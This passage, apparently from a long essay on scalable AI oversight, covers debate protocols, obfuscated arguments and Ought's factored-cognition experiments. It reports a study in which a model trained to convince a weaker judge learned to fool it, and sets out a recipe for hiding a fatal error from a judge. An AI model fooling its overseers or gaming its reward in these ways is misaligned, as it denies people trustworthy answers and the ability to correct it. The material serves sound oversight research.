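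The judge's work can be even smaller if Alice writes out a complete calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that for a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge never needs to read more than 23 bits. Twenty of these identify the step, and the other three are its two inputs and the result Alice claimed. Only the judge saves work, since Alice still has to write down about a million results.

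Some parts of this apply to human judges better than others. In a long mathematical proof, a judge may be able to see that a conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept, even without understanding many of the terms. Irving and colleagues expected this idea to make readers uneasy, and they didn't know whether people could make such judgments reliably. They also worried that people often reason with concepts that nobody can define precisely enough to check this way.

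Chance causes another difficulty, because every step of a simulation can look plausible while the whole is almost certainly wrong. Suppose Alice simulates a thousand tosses of a fair coin and reports that they all came up heads. Bob can't point to a faulty step, because heads is a plausible result for any single toss. In this case he could ask the judge to look at the total, but Irving and colleagues doubted that a similar check exists for every misleading simulation.

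### Questioning copies of a debater

A dishonest debater can also exploit vague words. Suppose Alice claims that there are six primes up to 12, when there are five. She says that four are "between 1 and 7" and two are "between 7 and 12". If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3, 5 and 7. If he challenges the second, she lists 7 and 11. Each answer sounds reasonable, but she has counted 7 twice.

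Bob could ask Alice what "between" means, but this becomes impractical when what she is describing is too large to spell out, such as the complete state of a vast computer halfway through a calculation. Alice can then keep changing the details to suit whichever half Bob challenges.

Cross-examination can stop Alice. Bob may question separate copies of her, who can't communicate with one another and don't know what has happened in the debate since he made them. He can then show their answers to the judge. Police interview suspects in separate rooms for much the same reason.

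For example, imagine a map with 2<sup>100</sup> countries and a short rule that determines which countries are neighbours. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no neighbours match. Nobody could write down the whole colouring. But if it has a mistake, Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour, and show the judge that both answered "red". If the copies make up colours as they go, Bob can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree, so Alice has to stick to one complete colouring.

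With cross-examination, debate can solve problems in NEXP as well as PSPACE. Solutions to NEXP problems may be exponentially long, and so far too long to read in full, but the judge still sees only a few short answers.

Making a liar commit in advance also helped in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues. They trained an image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs then took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9 per cent when the liar had to name a digit beforehand. This is good evidence that a judge with a narrow view can benefit from debate, but the programs that chose the pixels could see the whole picture.

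### Debaters with unlimited power

The theorems assume something similar. Irving and colleagues allowed their debaters unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues called theirs "all-powerful". In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. For numbers up to 100 digits long, the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cited would take about 10<sup>50</sup> steps. The judge could easily follow all 330 rounds, but no real debater could work out which half to challenge. A debater with limited power may be sure that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

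So only the judge is limited in these theorems. Each debater sees the whole problem, knows the right answer and chooses which part of the argument to discuss. Irving and colleagues wanted a safe method that could compete with unsafe ones, so they stressed that debate doesn't restrict how the debaters work. They also argued that debate has an advantage over ordinary amplification because it can work even if no human could think of the right subquestions. But this means relying on a very powerful AI, instead of a human coordinator, to choose how to split the problem.

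This supports the claim that overseers can check an answer in pieces without understanding all of it, at least where the rules for each step are precise. It gives much less support to the claim that limited workers can find the answer. The tree of workers can solve any problem in PSPACE without a powerful debater, but it works by trying every case, and most hard problems have far too many cases to try.

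The theorems don't show that limited workers will fail, either. Complexity classes describe how well a method works across every possible question of a given kind, but a scientist needs the answer to only one. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow explains that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, but AI models have begun to find proofs of important theorems anyway. Those proofs were hard to find for some reason other than the worst-case difficulty that complexity theory describes.

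The method that OpenAI's model found for 3-SAT is a sequence of trivial steps, any of which Turing's clerk could have carried out. Researchers had 27 years after the 1999 proposal to put those steps together, but complexity theory gave them no procedure for doing so.

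## Long arguments with one error that nobody can find

In theory, a debater with unlimited computing power can always find the mistake in a false argument, but people often can't. This became a serious problem when the AI safety researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

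The debates were about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and a judge had to choose. The first judges came from a crowdsourcing service, and many were careless. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves.

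The dishonest debaters had many other tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the new rules made both sides commit to explicit lists of claims. When a debater used true claims to give a false impression, the opponent could start a debate about whether the claims supported the answer. Cross-examination was harder to arrange, because nobody can copy a person. One solution was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. These rules didn't help when the honest debater didn't know where the error was.

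### A recipe for hiding an error

Suppose Alice has to defend a wrong answer. She looks for a related claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, but has only about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater might say. She then argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which. Whichever he challenges, she defends it with another claim of the same kind. After many rounds, either she is defending something true, or Bob has let her assume so many useful falsehoods that she can easily support a false conclusion.

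This works perfectly in formal logic. Suppose Alice defends the false statement that 1 = 2. She claims that the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi is even, and that if this digit is even, then 1 = 2. Nobody can check the digit. If it is even, only her second claim is false. If it is odd, only her first claim is false, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Barnes and Christiano showed how to split both claims again so that exactly one of the resulting four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds, Alice has 1,048,576 claims, and only one is false.

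Nobody would fall for this example, since the digits of pi have no bearing on whether 1 equals 2. In a physics debate, however, the intermediate claims do bear on the answer. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying. A reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the errors, and Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. The finding therefore depends mainly on the experience of a small group of debaters. But Christiano had helped to invent debate, so he had reason to hope for a different result.

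### Does RSA-2048 have factors?

Cryptographers made RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, by multiplying two large primes, and challenged others to find the primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody has published a fast method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer.

Bob says, correctly, that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. He runs one of the quick tests and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The first step of the proof is that a certain lemma is true. The second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it classifies a number as having factors.

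Alice says that the number has no smaller factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

She chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take at most about 2,000 choices.

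Bob can only say that one of Alice's claims must be wrong because his own argument is right. But Alice can say the same about his proof. However far they go into either argument, the judge hears one debater say that a step is correct and the other say that it has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge checks the steps, Bob's are always correct and Alice's are almost always correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in his proof. If nobody then finds a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find the mistake in Alice's argument is very weak evidence that her argument is correct. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments of Alice's kind. Barnes and Christiano used the example because it is simple, and considered the physics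 arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones. Mathematicians have also sometimes believed false proofs for years.

### What random checks can find

If neither debater knows where the error is, the judge can do little except check steps at random. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is false. A thousand random checks have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. The judge would need to check half a million steps to have a 50 per cent chance.

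A million-step argument would be easy to check if its conclusion could be wrong only when at least 10,000 of the steps were false. Checking 1,000 steps at random would then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing every false step. So the difficulty of checking an argument depends less on its length than on how many errors it takes to make the conclusion wrong.

A few errors can ruin many honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument about one of their physics problems, they had around 30 claims. The honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99 per cent sure of a single small claim. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely, there is a 74 per cent chance that all of them are true. With a hundred claims, the chance falls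 to 37 per cent.

This problem affects decomposition in general. When Hugh left out a limit in his count of sums, all his workers answered correctly and the total was still wrong, but anyone who looked closely at his split could have seen why. In an obfuscated argument, the split is valid and nearly every piece is true, so an overseer could inspect the split at every level and find nothing wrong.

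An honest expert would find it easier to tell the judge why she believes her answer, but her real reason may not consist of steps. Barnes gave the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will be messier than another. The physicist may be right nine times out of ten and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson can check step by step and that would make the layperson 90 per cent sure. She would have to construct a long argument that she never used herself, and she might not notice an error in it.

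Barnes and Christiano therefore expected debate to work mainly for knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, and less well for knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. This limit is serious because language models learn so much from examples. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that any theory of how people can oversee stronger AI should put learning at its centre.

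### From PSPACE to MA

The results about PSPACE and NEXP hold only if an honest debater can tell which path through an argument leads to the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions about problems in a much smaller class, MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, the wizard Merlin can write a reasonably short proof that will very probably convince King Arthur, and whenever the answer is no, nothing Merlin writes is likely to convince him. Arthur has to check the proof fast, but he may toss coins as he does so. Without the coins, MA would be the class NP. Debate between limited debaters can therefore settle little more than a judge could by checking a written proof.

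A reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument beforehand and let the opponent quote from it. Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined people would use debate in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down. The judge might still not need to read most of the written argument.

Amplification has a similar problem. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, so he asks each of a thousand copies of a model whether the number has a prime factor in a different range. None of the copies can work this out, but they have all learned that the answer to such questions is nearly always no, so they all answer no. At least 998 of them are right, because the number has only two prime factors, and Hugh wrongly concludes that it is prime. Barnes explained that, in general, the problem arises when a question is split into subquestions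 that include some the model can't work out. Overseers can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the entire tree of subquestions.

### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses how much debate can do if one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning and the other, Bob, points to a faulty one. Where a step depends on human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say.

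*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI has to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws and analyse the rest. Checking the whole analysis could take hundreds of expert judgements about whether a flaw is clear, whereas the debate needs at most one. If experts disagree, the judge may have to ask several of them about the disputed step, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the analysis.

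Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras called this debate "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even if a dishonest opponent uses far more. Alice can't hide an error from Bob because he can examine every step.

But the written argument may be impractically long. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10,000 steps, using learned shortcuts that people can't judge, and each shortcut takes 10,000 simpler steps to justify. Alice would have to write out 100 million steps. If she wrote only her own 10,000 steps and then justified one that Bob chose, the total would fall to 20,000. But she could then fill her argument with steps that neither debater can judge, and Bob wouldn't know which one to choose.

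The same post describes a way for Bob to show the judge that Alice is only guessing. If she claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in certain ranges, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her about the product, whose factors he knows. But this requires Bob to make up solved problems that look just like the original. That is easy for factoring, but for some problems, making up a solved example is as hard as solving a given one. A commenter pointed out that Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that Bob would then need a way to show that his problem was about as hard as hers. The researchers didn't have one, but they had found a different method.

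### Estimating instead of searching

That method was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025. Bob no longer has to find the error, and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the rules in a revised form:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks a yes is.
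2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are, including how they depend on one another.
4. If his new estimates imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If they imply the opposite, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they do the same with that.
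6. At the bottom, a human judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses points depending on how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

If Bob lies consistently, an honest Alice may lose points for a while, but eventually he has to contradict either himself or the human judge. Because the points at stake grow with every round, she then gains more than she has lost.

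Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each subclaim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but that one of the ten must be false. He has rejected her answer without locating the error. To gain points, Alice has to choose a subclaim he is badly wrong about, and she doesn't know of one. She will probably choose a true one, for which his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error this way through six rounds of splitting, there are a million claims at the bottom, and Bob's estimate for the one they reach is probably off by about one in a million.

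Similarly, a code reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a tangled program, but she can see that it probably has one and ask the programmer for tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice can answer all her subclaims and her argument is what they call stable, she can secure a certain average score by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score close to or below that level, and lowers it further the more often she lies. Training both debaters to win should therefore lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly.

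The proof that Bob can defend himself has important limits. He has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, so his work grows exponentially with their number. The bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and a billion billion for twenty. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The proof also assumes that Bob can draw on Alice's abilities, as he could if both were copies of the same model. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a lie on one of them.

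### Arguments that survive a few errors

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*.

Suppose that 66 out of 99 studies show that a drug works, and we conclude that a majority do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is about 4. If only 50 studies show that the drug works, one wrong study among them is enough to overturn the majority. The conclusion could then have up to a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 50.

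Without stability, a dishonest Bob could defeat an honest Alice. He could call a true answer false, then give estimates for its hundred parts that are each only one percentage point too low. Together, those small errors could support his lie, and Alice would gain very little by pointing out any one of them. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the judge can't rely on the debate to reward her. The protocol is meant to be safe in such cases, but it doesn't produce the answer.

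Stability is easy to define incorrectly. The 2025 version's definition had an error that affected the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and joined the original three authors on the revision.

One false step can ruin a mathematical proof, so proofs are usually unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could leave mathematical claims to a proof assistant, which checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But many important questions may fit neither group. For example, the design of a new kind of engine might depend on a long chain of engineering judgements that must all be right and that nobody can write in a formal language.

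### How much the new protocol changes

When the protocol came out in 2025, Barnes praised its mathematics but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She had always worried about how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated will never fall for one, but will also reject many sound arguments. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

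A defender of the protocol replied that obfuscated arguments threatened only debate's usefulness, and that most people who knew about them had probably not realised this and should change their minds a good deal. This is a fair answer on safety, since Alice had previously seemed able to win with an error that nobody could find. But people want debate because it might give them trustworthy answers that they can't check themselves, and Barnes's objection still applies to that use.

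Both sides agreed that researchers needed to find out how often true answers have stable arguments. In one proposed test, two debaters would see a textbook proof and argue over whether it uses a certain other theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. Describing a different correct proof wouldn't be enough. The debaters would have to argue about which way of proving the original theorem is natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence they could offer.

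Theorists have since found simpler rules that work for the same class of problems. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with better odds for those that matter more to the conclusion. In the drug example, he picks one of the 66 favourable studies. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so he has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If each study in turn depended on 99 further claims in the same way, and so on for five levels, there would be about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but Bob would need only about a thousand debates, on average, to catch Alice in a lie. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, and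 the guarantee holds for every question.

Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for judgements. For example, splitting a claim into ten parts, then each part into ten more, gives a million steps after six rounds. If every step has to be true and each raises a different question, Bob and the judge together would need to check at least 800,000 steps to be right 90 per cent of the time. Bob can do most of this checking for the judge, as in doubly-efficient debate, but then someone has to write out nearly the whole argument.

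This strongly supports Barnes's view. The theorem does not cover cases where Bob knows enough about the subject to see where to look, as a mathematician can sometimes see at once that a proposed lemma is false. But the physics debaters in 2020 evidently didn't have enough of that kind of insight.

Methods without a second debater have much the same limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI can prove its answer to a judge using few human judgements, provided the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by other researchers that no such method can work for every computation. They also suggest that asking several people the same question could make an answer more robust. This would help against careless judges, but one false step in a chain of a million would still invalidate the argument,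 even if anyone who looked at that step could see it was false.

### Training models to debate

Experiments with language models have so far told researchers little about obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models (one to eight billion parameters) in prover-estimator debates about long reading passages, but did not test obfuscation. Neither side clearly improved. In one sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50 per cent. Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. They did not claim to have refuted the theory, and models that can barely split a question are a weak test of it.

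Debate training has worked better with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win nearly every debate by writing long critiques.

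This is good evidence that an opponent can help a weaker judge. But the critic could read all of each solution, so it doesn't show whether an opponent would help when the error is hidden among a million steps.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefit from debates in a way that weaker models don't, so experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

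A more direct test would use the physics questions again. Some physicists could build obfuscated arguments on purpose, and others could look for errors without knowing which arguments were honest. In 2020, Barnes said she would be excited to see experiments like this. Even physicists who couldn't find a single error might be able to tell which arguments probably contained one, which is all Bob has to do in prover-estimator debate.

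## Experiments in which each person sees only part of a problem

Yudkowsky doubted that small pieces of thinking would add up, and Christiano suggested testing this with an experiment. From September to November 2018, Ought ran a modest version of it with volunteer programmers. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. This continued until someone computed the right answer.

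The problems came from Project Euler, the source of the puzzle about sums that make 100. Each would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes, so hardly anyone could have finished one in a single turn. The first player received only the problem, and later players inherited a shared document and a code editor. Project Euler checks answers immediately, so nobody had to judge the final result.

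A total of 103 programmers volunteered and began 40 problems. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. After about 48 hours of work, the programmers had solved four problems.

### Ten minutes each

On a puzzle called Prize Strings, the players built on one another's work and had the answer after three turns. Another puzzle, A Scoop of Blancmange, counts as a failure, although the players' answer after 13 turns was off by only 0.00000001.

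The longest chain had 41 players and worked on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The puzzle is to count the numbers below 10<sup>40</sup> that are both. The players' program recorded which digits had appeared so far in a number, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. That line was still there when the last player's time ran out. The program had become so complicated that the mistake was hard to find in ten minutes.

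A program with this mistake would leave out 9876543210, the only ten-digit number that meets both conditions, because it would have no record of the 9. If a player had used the program to count the ten-digit solutions, it would have returned 0 instead of 1. Anyone can do this small, self-contained check by hand, but a player who has spent most of a turn reading is unlikely to think of it. In an early report on the relay, Ought (2018) listed habits that seemed to help, including writing tests for parts of a problem, tidying the notes for the next player, and keeping a list of tasks that marked which ones were ready to start.

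One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that described everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading alone took the whole ten minutes. The player got furthest when someone had left a specific job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

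This is close to what the commenter under Yudkowsky's post predicted for ten-minute scientists. It also fits the critics' point about choosing how to split a problem. Writing the primality test was an ideal subtask, but an earlier player had to see that the problem needed one.

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, and it had good reasons to be cautious. In its early report, Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem, which is 70 minutes of work on each. Most chains stopped when a single programmer might still have been working. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Players also tended to need several turns to learn to leave the work in better shape for the next person instead of pushing ahead themselves. And nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone.

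The result of the 41-player chain is harder to excuse, because the players spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem that should have taken one player an hour and a half at most. The four solved problems do show that some work can be handed from one person to another, since each would have taken one person at least 20 minutes and nobody had more than ten. But they are weak evidence, because three people taking turns on a half-hour puzzle is not very different from one person solving it with two breaks.

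### A question that took two months

The relay limited only the players' time. Everyone could read the original problem and all the notes. Ought's other experiments were much closer to HCH. They used a web app called Mosaic, in which each person saw one question and could send subquestions to people who couldn't see the rest of the tree.

In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people, many of them from AI research organisations, met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. According to Ought, a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split. This is at least six times as long, and the total working time was even greater if several people worked on the question at once.

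The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It thought the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and preferred to limit how much text each person could read and write. It also introduced "oracles", people with full background knowledge who answered some subquestions directly so that the others could concentrate on the difficult branches. Using oracles saves a lot of time, but the experiment works as a test only if the organisers are right about which branches would have been easy to split.

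In March 2019, Ought switched from having people solve problems in pieces to having them evaluate other people's answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gave several reasons for the change. Checking is often easier than solving, and there is little point in using decomposition to reproduce good answers if experts or AI systems can already produce them. Ought had also found that solving problems in pieces required extremely large trees of subproblems for any task complex enough to be interesting.

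In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album reviewed in the music magazine Pitchfork, but could read no more than 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts replied to each one. A new judge then decided which reply was honest, and could ask further questions in the same way.

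One of these trees ran for over two months without producing an answer, even though 22 people had completed 195 pieces of work on 42 subquestions. Ought called this an extreme example, but trees were often too large, so it changed the rules. The two experts then chose one branch to argue about and conceded the rest, which saves work in the same way as debate.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably, even for album reviews. It had hoped that participants would discover good ways of splitting questions as they played to win, but most of the ones they found were too specific to the game's rules and to album reviews. Its own staff found the task difficult too. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work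 intensively on strategies.

Critics of factored cognition could reasonably count this in their favour, because it left the design of the split to specialists who could see the whole scheme. However, a good general strategy would have to be invented only once, and people who understood much less might then be able to use it on many questions.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler and produced clearer numbers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert then picked other quotes to undermine each step.

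No judge saw the review or the whole argument. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely one subclaim was given the quotes. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones, using 2,722 judgments. A complete argument had about four steps, and seven or eight people judged each step. Without any argument, people guessed correctly for only 20 of the original 51 claims, which is no better than chance.

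With the complete arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought got this result only by choosing a rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The rule took roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave for each step and rejected the argument if any of these was below 23 per cent. A rule that used a less extreme estimate and a threshold of 50 per cent accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that a small change in the rule could undo most of the benefit.

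The experiment also did not clearly show that splitting an argument further helps. In a shorter version, quotes supported the main claim directly, so there was only one step to judge. Using the rule that worked best for it, this version was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the longer one. Ought reported no significant difference. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because large trees are promising only if accuracy improves as arguments get deeper.

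The judges did catch some bad arguments. In nine of the arguments for false claims, they gave a very low estimate to at least one step, compared with only one of the arguments for true claims. They were worse at noticing when an argument left something out. In one argument, an expert claimed that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the critic's excitement that people were seeing it. But the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and the judges didn't notice that together they failed to establish the conclusion.

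Sometimes the missing information was spread through the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, they were described as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Anyone who had read the whole review could tell they were immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but it was hard to find a short quote that made this clear.

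In these errors, the second expert might have known exactly what was wrong but could reply only in quotes of at most 200 characters. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, by contrast, neither debater could find the faulty step. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals that made their own claims. That would probably have exposed the mistake about the film banned in China, so this failure is weak evidence against checking in pieces.

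A harder problem is that a passage can convey something that none of its sentences conveys alone. One film review described how Ruth deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic, and then meets a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected bigger trees to help in such cases, and hoped to show eventually that arguments five levels deep worked better than arguments two levels deep. It later turned to forecasting and to Elicit, its AI research assistant.

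Ought also acknowledged that its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and that they chose claims that suited two-level arguments. Both of these probably made the task easier than it would be for an arbitrary claim about a text, and the results were still mixed. Ought also acknowledged that some judges had seen other steps of the same argument, although it tried to exclude their answers.

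### Why informed groups choose the wrong candidate

Psychologists began studying groups in which each member has only part of the information long before anyone proposed factored cognition. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral.

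In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Between them, the four students had all eight good points, and Stasser and Titus warned each student that other group members might have information the student lacked. The students then gave back their descriptions and discussed the candidates from memory.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version where most students began by favouring B, discussion made the bias worse, raising B's support from 61 to 75 per cent. The seven divided groups that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

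Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because nobody's own information is enough to identify the best option. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later paper on group decisions, reports their finding that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. If that is a ratio of odds, a group with an 80 per cent chance of success when fully informed would have about a 33 per cent chance when its information was divided.

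People sometimes gain more from discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), which is mainly about language models, also tested human groups on three problems. Discussion raised the share of correct choices from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, but people who had all the facts from the start got 60.4 per cent right.

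The students in these experiments had no budget or promotion to compete for and still failed to pool what they knew. So shared interests alone do not get information to the people who need it. This bears on the argument that conflicting interests explain many of the failures of companies.

Even so, a hidden-profile group is very different from a tree of workers, because everyone in the group knows the overall question and forms an opinion before the discussion starts. This seems to cause much of the trouble. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had people study their own part of the information and then read a record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged everything, but these people still hardly ever found the best option. In a tree, a worker who doesn't know that a question concerns an election can't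 favour a candidate.

The groups also had no coordinator. A coordinator could have asked each student to write down every good and bad point about each candidate while they still had the descriptions. One worker could then remove the repeats and another could count the points, without needing to know what they were about. Candidate A would win with eight good points to four. For this problem, factored cognition would probably work better than an ordinary meeting.

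It works because the coordinator knows in advance what to ask for. In one problem that Li, Naito and Shirado used, four people had to choose a safe place to go. One knew that the river was just below the bridge to West City, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Neither fact was alarming without the other. A coordinator who had heard neither would have to think of asking about the river, or ask everyone for everything they knew and read it all. Reading everything is easy in a small problem, but in a large one it would require the wide view that factored cognition tries to avoid.

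### How much a small experiment can show

Ought introduced factored cognition with a thought experiment in which a tree with just two levels of assistants would need 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours to answer one question, if everyone used their full time. At a combined 150 hours a week, Ought's participants would have needed nearly four months. The tree that never finished had only 195 pieces of work. Experiments this small can't rule out that much larger trees would succeed at much harder tasks.

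The relay players also had only a few ten-minute turns to learn this way of working, whereas people spend years learning to do mathematics in the ordinary way. A fairer test would train the same team for months and compare it with equally skilled people working alone, given the same total hours.

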